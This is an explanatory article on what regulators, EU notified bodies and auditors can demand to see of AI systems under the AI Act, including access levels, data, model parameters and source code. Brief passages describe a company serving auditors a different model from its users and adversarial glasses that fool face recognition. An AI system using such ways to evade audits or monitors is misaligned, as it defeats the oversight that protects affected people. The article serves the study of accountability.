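# What regulators and auditors can demand to see of an AI system

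## What an outside assessor can ask to see

An AI audit systematically checks how a developer built an AI system and how the system behaves, using criteria fixed in advance. Companies audit their own products, and journalists and academics audit other people's, often without asking permission. Legally required audits are newer. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is among the broadest laws requiring them. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

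The Act sets binding technical requirements for high-risk AI systems, including tools for choosing among job applicants. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer or a hospital. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, a conformity assessment has to show that it meets the requirements, and for many systems the provider may do this assessment alone. Anyone else who wants to check the result has to get evidence from the provider.

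A hypothetical tool ranks job applicants. Its provider trained it on 200,000 old applications and the recruiters' decision on each. The tool reads each CV, sorts the applicant into a job category, computes a score between 0 and 1, and puts everyone above a cut-off on the employer's shortlist. The provider says that its decisions match those of experienced recruiters 85 percent of the time and that it treats men and women alike.

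### Why the provider's own statement is not enough

Workado, an American company, sold a detector for AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, according to a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, made public in April 2025. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleges that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, which would probably explain the low accuracy. Under the FTC's final order, Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence.

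A correct statement can also lack support. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed that argument using non-public material. It found that a staff survey cited in the report offered little evidence either way, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

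Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Frontier AI Auditing* for distrusting self-assessment. Developers have a limited view of the risks that their systems create outside the company, and the people who judge whether a product is safe work for a business that wants to release it. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said in a talk that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts that outside assessments can, "where appropriate", help to confirm safety claims and add independence.

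Self-declaration still has value. EU product law has long let manufacturers declare that many ordinary goods meet the rules, and these declarations carry weight because someone can ask for the documentation behind them. Brundage and colleagues describe a system in which manufacturers must test against agreed standards, keep detailed documentation and accept legal responsibility, while authorities spot-check goods on the market.

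### Who the outside assessors are

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor is part of the company, an external auditor is independent but works under a contract with it, and a third-party auditor has no such contract. This matters because a contract can determine what the auditor looks at.

Regulators have the strongest position because they can act against the company's wishes. Under the AI Act, these are mainly the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale and can order them corrected or withdrawn. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and can be built into other companies' systems.

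A notified body assesses certain products before they reach the market. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Act's definitions. A conformity assessment body carries out third-party testing, certification and inspection, and a notified body is one with official standing to do so under EU law. Many are private firms. The state decides which of them may do the work, but the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the firm.

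Independent auditors also work for a fee, for instance when a law requires an employer to have its hiring software audited. The last group is evaluators who have no legal power and work by agreement. METR, for example, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk study in its *Progress Report March–June 2026*. Such evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, which Brundage and colleagues consider a potential conflict of interest.

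### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

How much these assessors can find out depends on how much access to the system the provider gives them. The terms for levels of access come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The definitions of these levels refer to a model's weights and activations. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes on the way.

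| Form of access | What the assessor gets | What an assessor could do with the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Submit test CVs and compare the scores |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how nearly the tool put an applicant in another job category |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Search systematically for small changes to a CV that flip a decision; look for traces of an applicant's sex inside the model |
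| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results, staff | Find out what the tool learned from and why the provider built it that way |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three. An assessor may have every document about the ranking tool without ever having run it, or have all its weights without knowing anything about the applications used to train it. In an intermediate arrangement, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the assessor's programs run on the model while it stays on the provider's servers, so that nobody can copy the weights.

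Authors define white-box and grey-box access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and other records from a system in use but cannot see inside the model. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while Cen and Alur usually leave it out. Readers of an audit report that states only "white-box" therefore can't tell exactly what access the auditor had, and Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose this.

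Researchers disagree about how much access an assessor should ask for. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. It yields evidence about the finished model, exposes few trade secrets, and lets an auditor repeat the same test on many products. They concede that it is sometimes too little, but think access to everything is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues answer that an assessor who can only query a model can find failures but not their causes, and can miss rare failures altogether. Which side is right for a given audit depends on what the assessor is trying to establish, as the ranking tool illustrates.

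### What each kind of evidence can show

An assessor would naturally start with the technical documentation, in which the provider describes how it designed, trained and tested the system and continues to monitor it. The assessor learns from this documentation what the tool is for, what the provider claims to have tested and what other evidence ought to exist. Because the documentation is the provider's own account, the assessor still has to check its claims, such as a claim that the system treats men and women equally.

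An assessor can also ask to see the data. Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, distinguishes three sets by use. A provider fits the model to training data. It uses validation data to evaluate the trained model and adjust settings that training does not learn, partly to prevent overfitting, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. It uses testing data for an independent check of performance before release.

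Suppose men make up 90 percent of the successful applicants for engineering jobs among the 200,000 old applications. Anyone who holds the training data can find this by counting. But the count does not establish that the tool is biased, because developers can train many models on the same data, as Cen and Alur point out, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness.

The testing data help an assessor judge the claim of 85 percent. If they contain hardly any applicants over 50, the figure means little for older people. If they include applications from the training data, the figure is probably too high, because the tool was trained on the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, gives a similar warning about public tests. To check the ranking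 tool for such overlaps, an assessor needs to compare the training and testing data.

An assessor can test directly whether the finished tool treats women differently by using an API, an interface through which one computer system sends requests to another. They submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. A consistent difference is evidence against this tool, whatever the training data looked like. Finding no difference proves less, because a test of 1,000 randomly chosen CVs has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one application in 10,000 (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90).

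Queries also don't reveal why a system produces its results. Suppose the provider's source code rejects every CV with a career gap of more than a year before the model reads it. From outside, the assessor would see only that people with gaps never reach a shortlist, and might blame the model. The code would show the rule, as well as the objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to maximise. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 one objective in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Without the weights, though, the code does not determine how the trained model will score anyone.

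With access to the weights, an assessor can also run a more indirect test. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If a classifier cannot predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. For the ranking tool, an assessor would train a small classifier to predict each applicant's sex from the activations. If a capable classifier fails, that supports the claim of equal treatment. If it succeeds, the question remains open, since the model may hold information that does not affect the score. Researchers can measure by experiment how much such methods add in practice.

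Other evidence concerns the provider's conduct. Internal test results show what the company knew before it released the tool and point an assessor to weak spots. The company may have kept only the flattering runs, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors repeat a sample of the tests. Interviews can reveal how staff made decisions in practice, for example whether a manager overruled an engineer who had noticed low scores for women. Staff may misremember or hold back, so an assessor will want documents to check their accounts against.

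Suppose the tool works well at launch, but a year later, after employers start advertising remote jobs to a different kind of applicant, its agreement with recruiters falls from 85 to 70 percent. The provider's file, data sets and weights have not changed, so the decline shows only in records of use. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in data, model and conditions of use as reasons why earlier test results stop representing the current system.

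The main record of use is the log, which the system writes automatically as it runs. For the ranking tool, it might hold each CV, its score and the software version. The employer may well have the log. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats a business that deploys someone else's model as the typical holder of such records. To measure the decline, an assessor also needs the recruiters' own verdicts, which are in the employer's personnel files. Recruiters seldom look at applicants the tool has rejected, so there is hardly any record of its wrongful rejections.

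Incident reports and complaints can fill a little of that gap. A rejected applicant may notice something that nobody thought to test, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the general point that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often a tool fails, because most rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected.

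### Four questions to put to every case

Powers to obtain evidence can be compared by asking who may demand it, what they may demand, when they may do so, and how they can know that the evidence is complete and comes from the real system.

An assessor's access depends on who is asking because developers have strong incentives to limit it when they have no legal duty to grant it, as Casper and colleagues observe. Even where a duty exists, there are limits on what an assessor may demand. Cen and Alur give the example of California's consumer privacy law, which requires risk assessments from some businesses but specifies that nothing in that section obliges them to divulge trade secrets.

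Timing includes both when an assessor requests access and how long they have to do the work. An audit before release can prevent harm, but records of real use exist only after release, when an audit may come too late for the people affected. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators who work by agreement often get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

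The hardest thing to establish is that the evidence is genuine. Cen and Alur consider AI well suited to black-box audits because, unlike a human recruiter who knows that an auditor is watching, it will give the same answers in the audit as in practice, but this holds only if the auditor reaches the same system as everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines the case of a company that recognises the auditor's queries and answers them with a different model from the one its users get. The auditor can detect this only if they already know something about what honest answers would look like. For the ranking tool, an assessor could obtain real shortlists from an employer, submit the same CVs through the API and look for mismatches.

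A mismatch may also be innocent. If the employer raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 after the audit, the same model produces different shortlists. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also describe a "completeness problem", the difficulty of confirming that a company has handed over everything important. Their suggestions include drawing log entries at random, comparing public documents with private ones and protecting employees who report omissions. Even so, they expect audits of a few weeks or months to catch mistakes more readily than deliberate deception, and in January 2026 they judged that the audits needed to rule out deception were not yet feasible.

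In the meantime, assessors ask companies for information. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, although those answers came from OpenAI itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend a rule from financial auditing, that the auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

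## Before sale: notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The provider of the hypothetical hiring tool can put it on sale without any outsider having examined it. Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, along with education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and several others. For nearly all of these uses, the provider assesses its own system. Notified bodies assess certain biometric systems, as well as products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already regulate.

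### Which providers assess themselves

Under the self-assessment procedure in *Annex VI*, the provider makes three checks, which nobody else has to confirm before the sale. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets the Act. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system satisfies the requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that the actual design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

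Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. They include systems for emotion recognition, for sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and for remote biometric identification. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

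Whether a biometric system needs an outside assessor depends on technical standards, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Where these standards are missing, the Commission's common specifications take their place. A biometric provider that has fully applied either may assess the system itself or go to a notified body. It must go to a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied them only in part.

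For now, a company selling face recognition needs a notified body to assess its system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. That standard doesn't cover accuracy or data quality. Once the missing standards are published, the company may be able to assess the system itself.

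For products, the AI Act relies on older laws to determine which AI systems are high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, and if that law requires an outside assessment of the product. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that this classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. They work at the German Accreditation Body but write in their own names.

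Even then, the manufacturer may not need a notified body, because some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements.

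| System | Who assesses it under the AI Act before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, critical infrastructure and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric system, standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| The same, but for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | The market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
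| Medical device, toy or other product in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law prescribes, often a notified body |
| Vehicle, machine or other product in Section B of Annex I | No one; the sector's own law governs the assessment |

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission can, however, widen the requirement for outside assessment to cover hiring tools and the other self-assessed uses. First it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra assessments.

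### Annex VII, applied to a face-recognition system

A hypothetical company sells face recognition to football stadiums. Cameras at the gates photograph everyone who enters. A model turns each face into a list of a few hundred numbers, and software compares that list with the lists stored for 500 people the club has banned. If two lists are close enough, a steward gets an alert. The provider claims the system catches 98 percent of banned visitors and wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000, or four people in a crowd of 40,000. Assuming data protection law lets the club use the system, the provider has to take it through the procedure set out on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page.

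The provider applies to a notified body by submitting the documentation of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation for each. It also declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it can't apply to several at once and accept the first approval. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private firms that have contracts with the providers they assess.

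The Omnibus makes an exception for some large companies. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the AI Office is now responsible for pre-sale assessments of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. Most regulated products fall outside this rule, so it will mainly apply to biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition tool that a developer builds on its own language model. The Commission has a notified body do the assessment on its behalf. The provider still pays the body directly, but the Commission can take the task away from a body that does it badly.

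The notified body starts with the technical documentation, which smaller companies may submit in a simplified form that the body must accept. Under point 4.3 of Annex VII, the body also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, but only where relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for its tasks. A provider could offer a summary table and argue that the body needs nothing more, and the body could answer that it can't check a summary without the data behind it. Annex VII has no procedure for settling such a dispute, although the body can withhold the certificate.

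Where appropriate, the notified body can access the data through an API or other remote means, with security safeguards. The stadium provider could keep the photographs on its own servers while the body's staff search them from their office. The staff might count the faces by age, sex and skin tone, look for people who appear in both the training and the testing data, and check a few hundred randomly chosen identity labels.

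The counts matter because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose that dark-skinned women make up 5 percent of the crowd, or 2,000 people, and that the system wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them. Two of the four false alarms at each match would then fall on this group, but the overall rate would still be the one in 10,000 that the provider claims. If the testing data contain only 300 such women, there is a 74 percent chance that the provider's test produces no false alarm among them (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). With 3,000, the chance of no false alarm drops to about 5 percent.

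**Further evidence and tests.** A body that notices the thin testing data can use point 4.4 to require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests, for instance on 3,000 additional faces. If the provider's tests still don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It needs its own photographs to do this and a way to run the system, which amounts to black-box access.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides an assessor's work into controls, which concern procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. For the stadium system, an assessor could confirm that a steward can overrule an alert (a control) and compare the system's confidence scores with how often it is right (a test). The paper describes a persistent gap between the Act's general requirements and concrete checks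 like these. For example, the Act doesn't set a maximum rate of false alarms, so each notified body has to decide what rate is acceptable until the standards arrive.

A notified body can get access to the model and its relevant parameters only as a last resort. Under point 4.5 of Annex VII, the body must need this access to assess conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and must give reasons for its request. Access is subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. Annex VII doesn't mention source code.

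The stadium system's false alarms probably wouldn't justify such a request, because the body can measure them from outside and refuse the certificate without knowing their cause. Testing the system's resistance to manipulation is a better reason. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust against attack, and a banned fan might wear glasses printed with a pattern that keeps the model from recognizing them. A body that tries 200 patterns without fooling the system has learned fairly little. With the parameters, it can calculate which change to the pattern lowers the match score fastest, make that change, and repeat until the system fails or the score stops falling.

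To get the parameters, the body has to show that its other methods were insufficient, but if those methods have missed a fault, the body may have no sign that anything is wrong. Casper and colleagues warn that query-only audits miss rare failures, which suggests that this will happen. The body could instead argue that queries can't settle this type of question, whatever they found in the particular case. Point 4.5 doesn't rule out this argument, but a provider keen to protect its model would surely contest it.

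If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions, which might include the lowest match threshold a club may use. If the system fails, the body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the training data fall short, the refusal must explain what was wrong with them, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

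After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the provider to check that it still follows its approved quality management system, under point 5 of Annex VII. The annex doesn't specify how often these audits must happen. The provider must let the body into the premises where staff design, develop and test the systems, and the body may run further tests on the certified systems.

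The provider must also tell the body about any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or to require a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't trigger a new one.

It can be hard to decide whether a changed system is still the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it on new patient data for about a month while the hospital's own engineers make other changes. The provider insists that it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario argues that the Act has a rule for change over time but mostly leaves it to other laws to determine when two versions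 on the market together count as one system. If the stadium company releases a second version with a faster model, the notified body has to decide whether its old test results still apply.

### Sensitive data that the assessor may not see

Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Ethnic origin is one of the special categories of personal data, which EU data protection law generally forbids processing. Article 4a of the AI Act, inserted by the Omnibus, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or otherwise access the data, but Annex VII requires that the notified body be given full access to the data sets.

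Suppose the stadium provider has labelled 20,000 test photographs by ethnic origin. On a strict reading of Article 4a, the notified body is another party and may not see the labels. The article contains no exception for assessors, although one could argue that a body with a legal duty to inspect data does not count as another party. The legislators could have added an exception in 2026, but they carried over the conditions of an earlier provision, Article 10(5), as they explain in a recital.

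The conflict is narrower if Article 4a's condition covers only data that the provider processes under that exception, which seems the better reading. The ban on access then doesn't extend to the face photographs used to train the model, because the provider needs some other legal ground, such as consent, to process them. It also doesn't cover labels for age and sex, which are not special categories of data. Even on this reading, the notified body can't see the ethnic labels, which it needs to verify the provider's most sensitive claim.

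As a workaround, the body could write the test program, have the provider run it on the provider's servers, and receive only the totals for each group. It is debatable whether this counts as access, and the body would need some assurance that the program ran on the right data. The body could also recruit volunteers who consent to a separate test. That would avoid using the provider's data, but at the rates in the stadium example, the test would need thousands of people from each group.

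Article 4a also creates a timing problem, because it obliges the provider to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. By the time the notified body begins its assessment, the provider may have only its results and its record of why it needed the data. A list of planned guidelines on IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments, includes joint guidance from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. That guidance would be an obvious place to resolve the timing problem.

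### Models whose training data the provider does not hold

The right to see training data is of little use if the provider doesn't have them. The stadium company may have bought a finished face model and added only the camera software and the match threshold. In another of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers two border-control systems that rely on the same open-source models to find and classify faces.

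Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring the provider and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the agreement is between the two companies, and the article doesn't expressly include the supplier's training data or give the notified body any claim against the supplier. A careful provider would therefore make sure the contract gives the notified body a right of inspection.

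Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign anything, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A face detector that anyone can download would normally be exempt, and its developer may be a university group that has moved on to other work.

Article 25(2) applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by giving it a new purpose. The company that makes the change legally becomes the provider. The original provider has to supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The text of the amendments, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, doesn't require the original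 provider to prevent customers from doing this, so a sentence in the terms of sale might be enough.

A notified body can still test a finished system that uses a borrowed model. Photographs taken after the supplier finished training can't have been in the training data, so testing with them gives a fair measure of the error rates. The test doesn't establish whether the original training data were representative and reasonably free of errors, which the Act requires separately. The Act doesn't specify how far that requirement applies to a supplier's data, so one body might refuse a certificate where another would accept the supplier's summary. Since the provider chooses the body, the provider has a reason to look for a more lenient one.

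### The view of medical-device assessors

Notified bodies have their most relevant experience in medical devices. Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies for medical devices, points out in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members have assessed AI in devices for years. It expected the main difficulties to be legal and administrative.

Team-NB expected its members to need manufacturers' training and testing data in many cases. Each time, the two sides would have to arrange secure access and a data protection agreement, which the association thought might be too demanding for both. It also stressed that its members would concentrate on quality management and technical documentation, and that the Act doesn't require closer scrutiny of data sets by default. That is a fair reading of Annex VII, which allows access only where it is relevant and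 necessary. Team-NB's position also suggests that "full access" will be used only occasionally in practice.

The bodies' own tests raise another difficulty, because they need well-documented medical data independent of the training data. Team-NB warned that such data are scarce. If only a few good collections of labelled chest X-rays exist, for example, the manufacturer may well have trained on them already. The association hoped that the European Health Data Space, a planned EU framework for sharing health data, would partly ease the shortage, but not in time for the AI Act. The paper also lists source code among the things a notified body may inspect, but the provision it cites, Article 74(13), gives that power to market surveillance authorities.

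Team-NB has a stake in the designation rules because its members earn their income from assessments. It wanted them to be able to assess AI under their existing medical-device designations, without waiting for a separate designation under the AI Act. The Omnibus temporarily allows bodies already designated under a product law to assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law, if the authorities have checked them against certain of the AI Act's criteria. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A single application can cover both laws where the product law provides for it.

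According to a recital, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules reach medical devices. The article sets a deadline for applying for designation but none for obtaining it, so a body with a pending application might be able to continue after that date, though the wording is unclear.

The new Article 43(3) also widens what notified bodies examine in regulated products. The old version applied Annex VII's rules on data sets, further tests, model access and retraining. The new one adds the assessment of the quality management system and the periodic audits, including access to premises. The legislators called this a technical correction. They also gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to decide where an equivalent rule in a product law can replace one in the AI Act, so manufacturers don't yet know exactly which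 requirements their notified body will check.

### What applies now, and who is ready

No provider has to obtain a certificate yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It postponed only the parts of the Act on classification, technical requirements and the duties of companies. The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Parliament's timeline shows, and the starting date for Article 43 is still the Act's general one, 2 August 2026. States can therefore designate bodies now, and providers can prepare their applications.

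Each state first needs a notifying authority, the office that examines and designates the bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that not every state had formally named its authorities a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reported that some were behind. In the recitals of the Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators said that delays in national assessment frameworks and standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

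The number of bodies that states have designated so far is uncertain. Article 35, which DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* reproduces, requires the Commission to publish the authoritative list and keep it up to date. A total would be a rough guide to capacity, because states designate each body for particular types of system. The stadium company needs a body that can assess remote biometric identification and models that process images, so one that specialises in medical software may not qualify.

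Many systems will never reach a notified body, because the high-risk rules exempt systems already on the market when the rules take effect. According to a recital of the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. If the stadium company sells its first system in November 2027, it can keep selling that model to other clubs for years without a certificate, unless it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

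## After sale: market surveillance authorities, data sets and source code

Once an AI system is on sale, a market surveillance authority can force the provider to show evidence. For most high-risk uses, including the hypothetical hiring tool, it is the first outsider with that power. These authorities already check goods such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act lets them use their existing powers on AI systems and also gives them a right to see data sets and, under strict conditions, source code.

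Each EU country decides which office does this work, within the limits in Article 74 of the Act. The authority that supervises a regulated product, such as a medical device, normally supervises the AI in it too. Financial supervisors cover AI that banks and insurers use in direct connection with financial services. For policing, migration and the courts, the country must choose its data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions.

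It isn't always clear which authority is responsible. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, point out that the rule for banks could cover any AI that a bank uses or only the AI it uses for banking. If a bank buys the hiring tool, the financial supervisor is responsible on the first reading and another authority on the second.

### Powers over any AI system

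Market surveillance authorities get their basic powers from Article 14 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs checks on a wide range of goods. They can demand documents, technical specifications and data about a product, wherever the company stores them, and make copies. They can open investigations on their own initiative, enter business premises and inspect without warning. They can also buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

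*Article 74* of the AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends these powers to all AI systems the Act covers, high-risk or not. They apply to deployers as well as providers, so an authority could demand test results from the hiring tool's provider and ask an employer how its recruiters use the scores.

The authority could also open a customer account under an invented company name and submit test CVs. The provider would mistake the authority for an ordinary customer and have no reason to give it special answers.

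How much an authority learns from a covert purchase depends on where the model runs. A face-recognition camera that runs the model itself contains the weights, which an engineer may be able to extract. The hiring tool runs on the provider's servers, so a customer account gives only black-box access. Article 74 lets authorities inspect and reverse-engineer "remotely, as appropriate", but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou find no explanation of this phrase in the Act. They think it may mean only that the authority need not be in the same country as the company.

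Authorities must use their powers in proportion to the actual or potential harm, and a country may require them to get a court's approval first. Before making an order, an authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment. It can then order the company to correct the product, and can have the product withdrawn if the company does not.

Authorities can already use these general powers. On 2 December 2026, for example, a ban took effect on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, added the ban to the AI Act. An authority can demand documents from the maker of such an app or buy the app covertly. But the rights to data sets and source code concern high-risk systems, so authorities can hardly use them before the high-risk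 rules start in December 2027.

### Data sets on demand

Article 74(12) requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as the authorities' tasks require. Authorities don't need a complaint or a suspicion to use this right. Notified bodies have much the same right to data before a system is sold.

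An authority may request access years after a notified body would have. If the hiring tool's provider trained its model in 2027 and receives its first request in 2031, the provider may have already deleted the 200,000 old applications. According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, Martin Ebers and other legal scholars warned in 2021 comments on the draft Act that access could prove "unworkable" because the data sets might no longer exist. A duty to keep the data could also conflict with data protection law, which generally requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need.

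The legislators didn't act on this criticism, according to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou. Article 74 grants access to data sets but doesn't itself require the provider to keep them. An authority that wants to know how many of the successful engineering applicants were men may have to rely on the provider's own count.

Like a notified body, the authority may disagree with the provider about what is necessary. Article 74(12) grants "full access", but Article 78 limits requests to data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising the authority's powers. The hiring tool's provider could offer only the applications for engineering jobs, and the authority could reply that it has to compare them with those for other occupations. The Act gives no examples to settle such a dispute. When Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou wrote their commentary, the EU's highest court hadn't received any questions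 about the 2019 regulation, which had applied since July 2021.

### The source-code test

An authority can see the source code of a high-risk system only if it makes a reasoned request and meets both conditions in Article 74(13). First, it must need the code to assess whether the system satisfies the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Second, it must have exhausted the tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

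Suppose the hiring tool's code contains the rule against career gaps of more than a year, and parents returning to work complain to the authority in 2029. The technical documentation doesn't mention it. In the training data, recruiters shortlisted 12 percent of applicants with long gaps and 20 percent of the others, which doesn't explain why the tool shortlists none of the applicants with long gaps. The authority then uses a covert account to submit 200 CVs, each in two versions. The versions with an eleven-month gap get ordinary results, but those with a thirteen-month gap never reach the shortlist. This cut-off looks like a hand-written rule, but a trained model could conceivably have learned something similar.

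An authority would do well to base its request for source code on the requirements for risk management, documentation or human oversight. If it only wants to establish how the tool treats people with career gaps, the provider might reasonably object, as with the stadium system's false alarms, that the authority can act on the fault without knowing its cause. But it would need the code to check whether the documentation leaves out a rule that the programmers wrote.

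Notified bodies must meet a similar condition when they ask for a trained model and its parameters. Annex VII requires that other reasonable means have been both exhausted and insufficient, whereas Article 74(13) requires only one or the other. A market surveillance authority is therefore better placed than a notified body to argue from the start that testing would not answer its question.

| Evidence | Notified body before sale | Market surveillance authority after sale |
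|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider submits it | On demand |
| Training, validation and testing data | Full access where relevant and necessary | Full access where relevant and necessary |
| Trained model and parameters | On reasoned request, if necessary and if other means are exhausted and insufficient | No specific rule; perhaps under the general powers |
| Source code | No specific rule | On reasoned request, if necessary and if tests and documents are exhausted or insufficient |
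| Covert purchase | No specific rule | Yes |

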